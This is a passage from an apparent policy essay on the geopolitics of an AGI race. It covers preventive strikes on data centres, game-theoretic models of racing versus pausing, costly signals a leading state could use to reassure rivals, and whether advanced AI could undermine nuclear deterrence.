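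According to a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Advocates of racing are trying to persuade governments of these things. According to Import AI, this creates a dilemma for everyone who works on AI policy, because explaining powerful AI to politicians could make war more likely.

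A war that began over something else could also make an attack easier to contemplate. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. IAPS says that once fighting over Taiwan had begun, strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This may be because a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may have better weapons. This is the more worrying half of their result for anyone hoping that a state with AGI would hold back. A state that repeatedly bombed a rival's data centres to keep its monopoly would not be showing restraint, even if the rival survived.

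If preventive attacks are unlikely, MAIM is unlikely to stop anyone. The leading state might then reach superintelligence without being attacked, and other countries would depend on its restraint after all.

### The Manhattan trap

Some realists draw a more cooperative conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if both were true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

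A rational rival that understood what it was about to lose might risk a limited war to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. The rival might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no need to race against it. The United States might keep its project secret, but such a project would need enormous data centres, and spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or the rival might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety. They also think a decisive advantage would probably require very rapid improvement in AI, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a successful project could give too much power to the few people who ran it.

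A government might build superintelligence despite the risk of extinction. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to finish its system and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the world. A government that cares only about national survival regards conquest and extinction as equally bad, so it chooses the 10% chance of disaster over the 20% chance and builds.

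This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it kept control it might leave the United States alone. If the United States puts the chance of Chinese restraint at about 56%, building and holding back are equally safe, because 20% × (10% + 90% × 44%) is about 10%. If it puts the chance higher, holding back is safer. An agreement could also make holding back safer, without any trust in China's intentions, if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%.

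The example looks much worse for everyone else. If China would have the same 10% chance of losing control, the risk of extinction is 2% when the United States holds back and 10% when it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of more than 10%, just as some people in the Cold War preferred nuclear war to defeat.

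### When each side would rather hold back

Opponents of an agreement often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The outcome is then stable if both sides hold back or if both race.

The payoff table in their paper does not match this description. By convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2, and one that defects while its rival cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is then always better (10 rather than 0 if the rival cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if it defects), so neither state would need to trust the other. Katzke and Futerman probably swapped the two mixed cells by mistake.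 With the swap undone, the payoffs to each state are:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9, or about 11%. This low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman can say inspections need not be perfect.

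The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they expect a lone race to bring a serious risk of war, runaway AI or the end of democracy at home. If the value is 9, holding back is the better choice only if the state is at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back too. Above 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a number above 10. Inspections could not then sustain an agreement without a penalty for cheating, since each side would want to race even if it was sure that the other was keeping its word.

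How much a state values being left behind depends on whether it expects the winner to show restraint. Being left behind is worth 0 if the winner is expected to do its worst, and realists would say that a careful government should assume so. But suppose that losing to a restrained winner would be worth 4. If a state thinks the chance of restraint is more than 25%, being left behind is worth more to it than the 1 it would get from a race. It then no longer needs to race out of fear, and as long as winning alone is worth less than 10, it should hold back whatever its rival does.

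This is a little too generous, because one side also loses when both race, and that loser too would benefit from a restrained winner. If each side would lose half of such races and nothing else went wrong, the state would have to put the chance of restraint above 50%.

Even a state that trusts its rival to use victory with restraint is still tempted to win. If winning alone is worth 12 and losing to a probably restrained rival is worth 3, each state wants to race when it expects the other to hold back, and to hold back when it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this chicken. A reassuring leader might persuade its rival to stop and then race ahead unopposed. Sincere restraint would help more, because a state that doesn't intend to exploit its victory has less to gain from winning.

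### A selfish reason to pause

In other models, the outcome depends heavily on fear of losing control. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* presents the race as a traditional prisoner's dilemma. But another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that cooperation may become possible once a model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

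*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the Leuven model that the New Indian Express used. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. But if the states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

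Belief in a restrained winner lowers *W*. Suppose that a state values defeat at 0.6 if the winner is restrained and at 0 if it is not. For two evenly matched states, the formulas in Roussel and colleagues then give these results:

| Chance that the winner is restrained | *W* | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
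| 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.9 |

A state that regards extinction as no worse than conquest, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, has a *C* of 0 and would race in every row, though only narrowly in the last. A state that thinks extinction far worse than conquest, with a *C* of 10, would pause in every row, even against a rival that raced and had no restraint. Between these extremes, a state that trusts the winner more needs less fear of AI to pause.

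The weaker state's trust matters most. If one state is far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning on equal terms, it will join a pause when *C* is above about 0.4, even if it expects no restraint from its rival. The weaker state will join only when *C* is above about 2.8, but that threshold falls to about 0.5 if it becomes certain that the winner would be restrained.

In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk. They also argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising, and cite surveys, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

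In this model, a state that pauses slows down enough to make its AI safe, but it can still build superintelligence. One of the two states eventually wins even if both pause, and if they are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of losing. If the winner then shows no restraint, the loser gets nothing, just as it would have after a race in which nobody lost control.

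## The case that a state could prove it would hold back

If rivals are less likely to race or attack when they expect the winner to show restraint, a state that intends to show restraint has good reason to prove it. Patell and Guest have made the most detailed attempt to work out how the United States could do so. They doubt that their measures would fully reassure a rival that is sure both that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wants to use that advantage to destroy other governments, but they hope to reassure a rival that is unsure.

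A state can try to show rivals what it intends, or it can make breaking its promise of restraint unprofitable or impossible. Showing its intentions is enough if the state is peaceful and rivals have misjudged it. If its later leaders might be tempted to attack, the state also has to limit what they could gain by attacking.

### Why rivals discount a rising power's promise

Patell and Guest call the main difficulty the power shift problem. How the United States behaves today, when other countries can retaliate or withhold trade, may be a poor guide to how it would behave if they could not. Penalties would also become weaker, because a fine that would hurt now could be trivial to a country that superintelligence had made many times richer. The type shift problem (leaders leave office or change their minds) makes this worse. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so rivals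 have no record to judge by and may assume that anyone who gained such an advantage would want to use it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a preventive war. In a model he takes from the political scientist James Fearon, two patient states bargain over territory, and one of them is about to become stronger. The declining state attacks if the coming fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the territory's value that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. For example, if war would destroy 20% of the value, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

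The same model helps explain how weak states survive. If a strong state is certain to win a war but would destroy 20% of the prize by fighting, it will settle for 80%. The weak state keeps the rest without needing any promise. But Powell assumes war will be as destructive after the shift as before it. A decisive strategic advantage would let the winner fight with little destruction, and the loser would keep only what the winner chose to leave it.

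Superintelligence is helpfully unusual in that somebody has to decide to build it. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs about power shifts that come from military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state doesn't invest because it expects them to attack if it does, so there is no war. But this openness keeps the peace by stopping the programme, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to do with threats of sabotage. A state that intends to go ahead still has to convince others that it will show restraint afterwards.

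### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can promise to behave well, so rivals look for a costly signal, an act that reveals or changes a state's intentions because it carries a cost. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that they will suffer for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these differ both in when the state pays and in whether the payment depends on what it does later. That leaves room for two more:

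| | The state pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | Sunk costs: mobilising troops | Reducible costs: building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly |
| **It pays later** | Installment costs: maintaining a nuclear base abroad | Tied hands: making a public promise that voters will punish leaders for breaking |

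These examples mostly come from research on threats, in which a state tries to show it is willing to fight. Patell and Guest apply the same scheme to promises of restraint, for which two of the four kinds are almost useless.

Sunk costs fail to prove restraint because an aggressive state gains more from looking peaceful than a peaceful state does. Suppose a preventive war would do the leading state 5 units of harm, and dominance is worth 100 units to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 5 on a gesture that prevented the war, but the aggressive one would spend up to 105, because avoiding the war would also let it gain dominance later. If Washington gave away billions of dollars to show goodwill, Beijing would therefore learn nothing about which kind of government it was facing. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since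 a binding pledge to give the money every year would cost an aggressive government no more than a restrained one.

A gesture can be more informative if it would be a bigger sacrifice for an aggressive government than for a peaceful one. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was better evidence than a gift of money, because a government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed the tanks. The AI equivalent would be giving up something that is essential for conquest but has few other uses. It is hard to think of an example, because the same system might design both vaccines and weapons.

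Tying hands is more promising because it penalises only a state that breaks its promise. The usual penalty is what political scientists call audience costs, the political damage that leaders suffer at home or abroad for going back on their word. Democracies are supposed to be good at tying their hands, since opposition parties and newspapers can publicise a broken promise. But American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments normally punish a state that cheats when they next deal with it, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need them.

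There is also some doubt about how much audience costs matter in ordinary crises. Quek quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Patell and Guest are a little more hopeful, and cite a survey experiment in which reputation helped make assurances credible. They also point out that a conqueror would lose the chance to lead a prosperous world that admired it, but they think this loss is probably too small to make a promise of restraint credible without other measures.

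With a reducible cost, the state pays first and recovers its money by keeping its promise. For instance, it could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked. Such a cost does not depend on voters caring about China or on foreign governments keeping their influence. Quek ran experiments in which 1,707 American adults judged whether a fictional country would carry out a threat of war over territory. Reducible costs made the threat more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high. But the country in those experiments recovered its costs by going to war, and participants were not asked to judge a promise to leave a helpless rival alone.

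### How large the penalty has to be

Patell and Guest adapt the models of Fearon and Powell to work out when a promise would hold. State A is developing powerful AI, and state B is its rival. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B can only estimate the chances. A begins by making a promise that carries a penalty, *m*, for breaking it. B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. The payoffs are:

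| Outcome | State A gets | State B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks early | −*c* | −*c* |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and an aggressive A attacks | *V*ᴅ − *m* | −*V*ʙ |
| B waits and a restrained A attacks | −*m* | −*V*ʙ |

Here *c* is the loss from an early war, *V*ᴅ is the value of dominance to an aggressive state, and *V*ʙ is what B loses if A attacks later, which is more than *c*.

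The game is easiest to solve from the end. A restrained state has no reason to attack. An aggressive state attacks if the value it places on dominance, *V*ᴅ, exceeds the penalty, *m*, so a promise binds it only if *m* is at least as large as *V*ᴅ. When the penalty is that large, both kinds of state make the promise and keep it, so B can safely wait even though it never learns which kind it faces.

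When the penalty is smaller, an aggressive state makes the promise anyway, waits until it is strong enough and then attacks. Patell and Guest prove that in the basic model B can never tell the two kinds of state apart by who makes the promise, because an aggressive state would always rather pretend than suffer an early attack.

They find one exception, which is that an aggressive government may be so afraid of a surviving rival that it would rather fight a war immediately than gain its advantage and leave it unused. If the penalty is also at least *V*ᴅ + *c*, that government will refuse to make the promise. Its refusal reveals that it is aggressive, and B attacks. In Powell's account of 1939, better information likewise made war more likely, because Britain became readier to fight as it grew more certain that it could not satisfy Hitler.

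The required penalty could be enormous. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, and the penalty has an even chance of being imposed, it has to be at least 200. However, the model has only one kind of aggressive government, and real leaders differ in how much they want to dominate other countries. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the next president is restrained, a 30% chance that dominance is worth 20 to the president, and a 20% chance that it is worth 200. A penalty of 30 that was sure to be imposed would not deter the most aggressive president, but it would raise the chance of restraint from 50% to 80%. Whether that prevents a war depends on how much reassurance the rival needs.

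### How sure the rival has to be

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would lose 5 in an early war and 20 if it were attacked later. If the other state is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 20 times the chance of an attack. It therefore waits only if it puts that chance at 5/20 (0.25) or less, and so the probability of restraint at 0.75 or more.

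If the rival thinks there is only a 30% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, it needs much less reassurance. Even if the other state was sure to be aggressive, the rival would lose 6 on average by waiting (30% of 20), barely more than the 5 it would lose in a war. It will wait if it puts the probability of restraint at about 0.17 or more. Real governments have grounds for such doubt. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), with contributions from experts, considered whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or would mainly put destructive power into more hands.

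The possibility of a change in leadership can lead a rival to attack a government it now trusts. Suppose the rival is 90% sure that the present government is restrained, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a restrained government will become aggressive before it has the advantage. The probability that the government is restrained once it has the advantage is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. A rival that is certain the advantage is coming needs this probability to be at least 0.75 to wait, so it attacks. A rival that thinks the advantage is only 30% likely still waits.

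But the rival's uncertainty may disappear as AI improves. With the same numbers, a rival that puts the probability of restraint at 0.63 will attack once it thinks a decisive strategic advantage is more than about 68% likely. So a promise that prevents an attack one year could fail to prevent one the next, even if nothing had changed in Washington except the quality of its AI. Patell and Guest also warn that a government may not learn until too late whether its rivals believed it.

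Reassurance is also better at preventing war than sabotage. If the rival would lose only 1 by stopping the programme with a cyberattack, and was again certain that the advantage was coming, it would attack unless it thought the probability of restraint was above 0.95. Few governments will ever be that sure about each other. A nuclear war could be nearly as bad for the rival as conquest, so it might need very little reassurance to decide against starting one.

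### What a government could do now

Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. American officials could keep telling Chinese officials that they have no plans to threaten China's survival, and could emphasise uses of AI that benefit both countries, such as curing diseases. Regular meetings would help with the type shift problem by giving China fresh evidence about each new group of officials. But private assurances require no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would give them too. A president could also appoint people who have shown over their careers that they care about other countries' sovereignty, though holding so much power might change their views.

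Patell and Guest also propose adding respect for sovereignty to model specs, or constitutions, which are documents that AI companies publish to describe how their systems should behave. The companies then train the systems to follow them. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. An AI trained on the same principle would refuse to help plan a conquest, although an AI that refuses orders raises other questions about who is in control. The main flaw is that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply train the refusals away. Patell and Guest therefore suggest rules inside government that would restrict access to any altered copies, audit their use and require a public process for changing the spec. These rules would make a secret change harder, but a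 president could still order one.

A larger reform would give Congress more control over the use of force. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often fought without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who does this has to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. The Trump administration said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

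A law that required the president to consult Congress before any first strike would give opponents a chance to object and make it politically riskier to ignore them. Much would depend on its wording. A bill from 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems could fall outside those terms, because it could disable a rival in an afternoon without involving soldiers. Congress might also approve the attack, particularly if the president presented it as defending an ally.

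Covert action is another gap. Presidents normally have to notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but they can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress, or give it afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that the White House and Congress have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest think these exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose a fixed deadline for giving notice, and a requirement to notify more committees when an operation amounts to the use of force.

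Patell and Guest would apply similar reforms to the Pentagon's most secret weapons, which it develops in special access programmes. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few members and staff of the relevant committees hear about them. Congress could forbid such waivers for weapons designed with AI. But this law might convince China that the United States was about to have secret AI weapons. Patell and Guest accept this risk because the law would be only weak evidence that a decisive strategic advantage was near.

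Patell and Guest think none of these steps would be enough alone, and want the United States to combine several. But the steps are not independent, because the same president could order the retraining of the model, replace the cautious officials and claim that the war-powers law did not apply. A rival that feared this would find the five measures much less reassuring than if each had to be overcome separately.

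They leave it to later research to adapt the measures to other countries. China would find some of them difficult, because it has no independent legislature to consult and no free press to expose a broken promise. But it made a comparable promise when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, pledging never to use such weapons first. For decades it kept a small arsenal that was badly suited to a surprise attack. Many American officials doubted the pledge even then, and China's recent nuclear build-up has given them more reason to doubt it. The small arsenal was better evidence of restraint than the pledge, but only while China kept it small.

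### Hostages, shields and automatic penalties

The strongest reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. A rival that trusted such a guarantee would not have to judge anyone's intentions or predict the next election. The United States might, for example, build AI that lacked the abilities needed for conquest, or AI that had them but would never use them that way, even if its operators ordered it to.

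Developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI systems will refuse dangerous requests. Features built into computer chips might one day limit what an AI can do, but the engineers who proposed them think the technology could take several years. Before trusting a state's restraint, rivals would also have to confirm that its known systems were harmless and that it had no secret ones. Even a harmless system could help scientists invent things with military uses, and banning all such research would give up much of the benefit of AI.

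If AI helps to build its own successors, each generation would also have to refuse to build one without the guarantee and resist attempts to remove the guarantee. But developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. A guarantee that nobody could remove might increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and someone could use the same technique to make a bad principle permanent.

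Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that offer less than a complete guarantee, though they think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. In the most practical one, the United States would place many of its AI chips as a hostage in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips could stay abroad indefinitely while remaining useful, so there would be no date after which the United States could safely cheat.

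The problem is keeping the deposit large enough as the economy grows. Assets worth 10% of American output today would be worth less than 1% after ten years of growth at 30% a year. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A very powerful country might also take its property back by force, although it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. Choosing a host could be difficult too. China might not trust an American ally to destroy the chips, and the United States would be very unlikely to send them to an ally of China.

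In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described active shields, which are weapons that can only defend. A shield might fire only after detecting an attack, or a missile might disable itself on entering another country's airspace. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers rather than the whole state. A shield that responds to attacks would have to detect them reliably, even though its owner could fake one to unlock the weapons and an enemy could hide one to keep them locked. A missile that only has to detect its own location would be harder to fool. No such design would reassure other countries if the state kept enough ordinary weapons to attack them.

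Automatic penalties would punish an attack without waiting for anyone to decide. For instance, a switch might cut the power to important American military data centres if there were clear evidence that the United States had struck first. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A switch inside a data centre would not need their cooperation. However, an enemy could attack by faking evidence of an American first strike, causing the United States to turn off its own computers. Washington could also build new data centres without the switch.

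### Is reassurance a concession?

Some Americans would object to giving China any assurance. Patell and Guest reply that the purpose is to protect the United States, which would suffer badly in a war with another major power even if it won. The measures are worthwhile if the loss they impose on the United States is smaller than the expected loss they prevent. If a war would mean a loss of 100 units, and reassurance cut the chance of war from 5% to 3%, the United States should be willing to accept a loss of up to 2 units. At times during the Cold War, it made this kind of choice and designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

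Assurances also make threats more effective. A threat to punish China for invading Taiwan can deter an invasion only if China expects to avoid the punishment by not invading. If Chinese leaders think the United States will overthrow them as soon as it can, they have less reason to hold back. The promise Patell and Guest have in mind would require the United States to give up only the option of destroying its rivals. A government that never intended to do that would lose very little by making the promise.

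The objection has more force against the stronger measures. Chips held abroad are vulnerable to theft and blackmail, and a shield that failed to recognise an attack would leave Americans undefended. Patell and Guest also worry that once the United States could bind itself reliably, adversaries might press it to make other commitments. China, for example, could ask it to abandon Taiwan and describe that as respecting Chinese sovereignty. Any workable promise would need a clearly defined scope.

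### Restraint without relying on promises

Other American proposals from 2026 rely less on the leader's promises. In their paper on grand strategy for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States should reduce its military commitments and concentrate on its economy. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, because nuclear deterrence protects the American homeland. They think a Chinese lead would matter only if it grew large enough to undermine that protection.

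If Washington followed this advice for years, it would gain a reputation that makes its promises easier to believe, but its current reputation is different. Lonergan and Jensen describe overseas raids and threats to seize territory in the first year of Trump's second term. They also expect AI to let the military replace many of its people with machines. That would save money, but it would make it easier for American leaders to go to war, so other countries might be less reassured by a reduced American presence abroad. Lonergan and Jensen's argument also depends on nuclear deterrence, which a decisive strategic advantage would remove.

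Mazarr proposes a different promise, in which the United States and China would each commit not to attack the other's AI programme while it was under development, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate anyone. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. In the simplest model in Root's paper for RAND, each country does best by sabotaging the other, even though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Mazarr therefore wants each side to keep up with the other's AI, watch it closely and make its own systems hard to destroy, so that neither would gain much from sabotage.

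He can rely less on promises because he does not expect anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage suddenly. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that new discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts also expect gradual change. If he is right, each country will have time to respond to the other's gains, and neither will have to depend on the other's goodwill. But he accepts that a single dramatic breakthrough could change how both sides think. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a plan that depended on the two countries staying roughly level would probably fail.

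Frelinger and Mueller rely even less on promises. Their plan for a more resilient AI industry draws on the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that could survive an attack on its AI industry would be under less pressure to strike first. But they also plan to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, which China could see as an attempt to remove its means of retaliation, just as missile defences alarmed both superpowers in the Cold War. China's own resilience might do more to reassure it, because if its leaders were confident that they could still retaliate against an American attack, they would have much less need to believe an American promise.

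## The case that rivals would still be able to resist

Some scholars of international security think China could still retaliate no matter how good American AI became. If they are right, no country will gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, and the winner's goodwill will matter much less than optimists or realists suppose. James Fearon makes this case in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made a similar case in *Foreign Affairs* and later in a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

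Nuclear weapons protect a country as long as enough of them would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in making it do anything it strongly objects to. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can usually win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will probably accept more risk than one that only wants more power. So superintelligence could make the United States many times richer than China without enabling it to overthrow the Chinese government.

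### What a disarming strike would need

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy them along with the silos and bombers at almost the same moment, and shoot down whatever the surviving forces launched. It would also have to stop the victim's leaders from ordering a launch and protect its own command systems.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes, and underwater drones could then follow each submarine. But Winter-Levy expects the defending state to jam the sensors and use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be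 ruinous. Fearon mentions a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move their submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles and hide in tunnels or under bridges. AI has more obvious promise for finding them, because the United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine. But the defender's best countermeasures are cheap. It can hang netting over roads, build fake launchers or drive the real ones faster.

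Nuclear command systems are highly redundant. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to retaliate if Britain is destroyed. Fearon thinks governments could keep AI hackers out by rigorously disconnecting their nuclear systems from other networks. That would help, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no connection to the internet.

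At present, the attacker could not stop many of the surviving missiles. The United States has only 44 interceptors for this purpose, each with about a 55% chance of success, according to the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* They would stop about 24 warheads. Suppose that AI helped to build a defence that stopped 95%. If 100 warheads survived the first strike and each was heading for a different city, about five would still get through. China has roughly 600 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy five-sixths of them just to get the number down to 100. The result improves quickly if the first strike does better:

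| Warheads that survive the strike | Share the defence stops | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 6 | 95% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 6 | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently. In a real attack, one new kind of decoy might fool every interceptor, so the outcome would be less predictable than the table suggests. States could also deliver warheads without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles, and Fearon thinks that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along drug-trafficking routes.

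Nuclear strategists disagree about how many losses would be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating, so destroying the other 90% would achieve little. American policy has long placed more value on limiting damage, since losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A president who shared that view might be bolder in a crisis even without being able to disarm China.

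Nobody could rehearse an entire strike on a rival's nuclear weapons. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might reasonably doubt it, and a strike would put American cities at risk if the AI were wrong. This is probably the best argument for expecting deterrence to last. But a navy can rehearse part of the attack by trying to find its own submarines, and a president might trust an AI that had been right about everything else. A reckless president might attack without much certainty.

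### Cheaper weapons and a surprise attack

Pimpale thinks that deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he supposes that a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The defence loses at those prices, because its rival can always add missiles more cheaply than it can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival had no comparable AI, the advantage would shift to the defence. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space, plus radar satellites that track submarines and launchers.

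He expects AI to cut military costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating office work and engineering. His figures don't quite support this. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, it would also have to cut production and launch costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. This may be possible, since many components are expensive only because companies make so few of them. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

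A surprise attack in peacetime would also be easier than one in a crisis. Pimpale notes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so only a handful of their submarines are in unknown positions. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a government more willing to consider an attack.

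China could reduce this danger by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road. But these precautions are also dangerous. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces might let junior officers launch missiles. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

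### The Gulf War and weapons nobody has imagined

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, because AI would speed up military research so much. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to defeat even nuclear deterrents. Billions of automated scientists might, for example, invent mouse-sized drones that could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces.

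The 1991 Gulf War shows how badly a large army can lose to a better-equipped one. It is weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Technology was also only one reason for the result. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that its weapons were so effective only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes.

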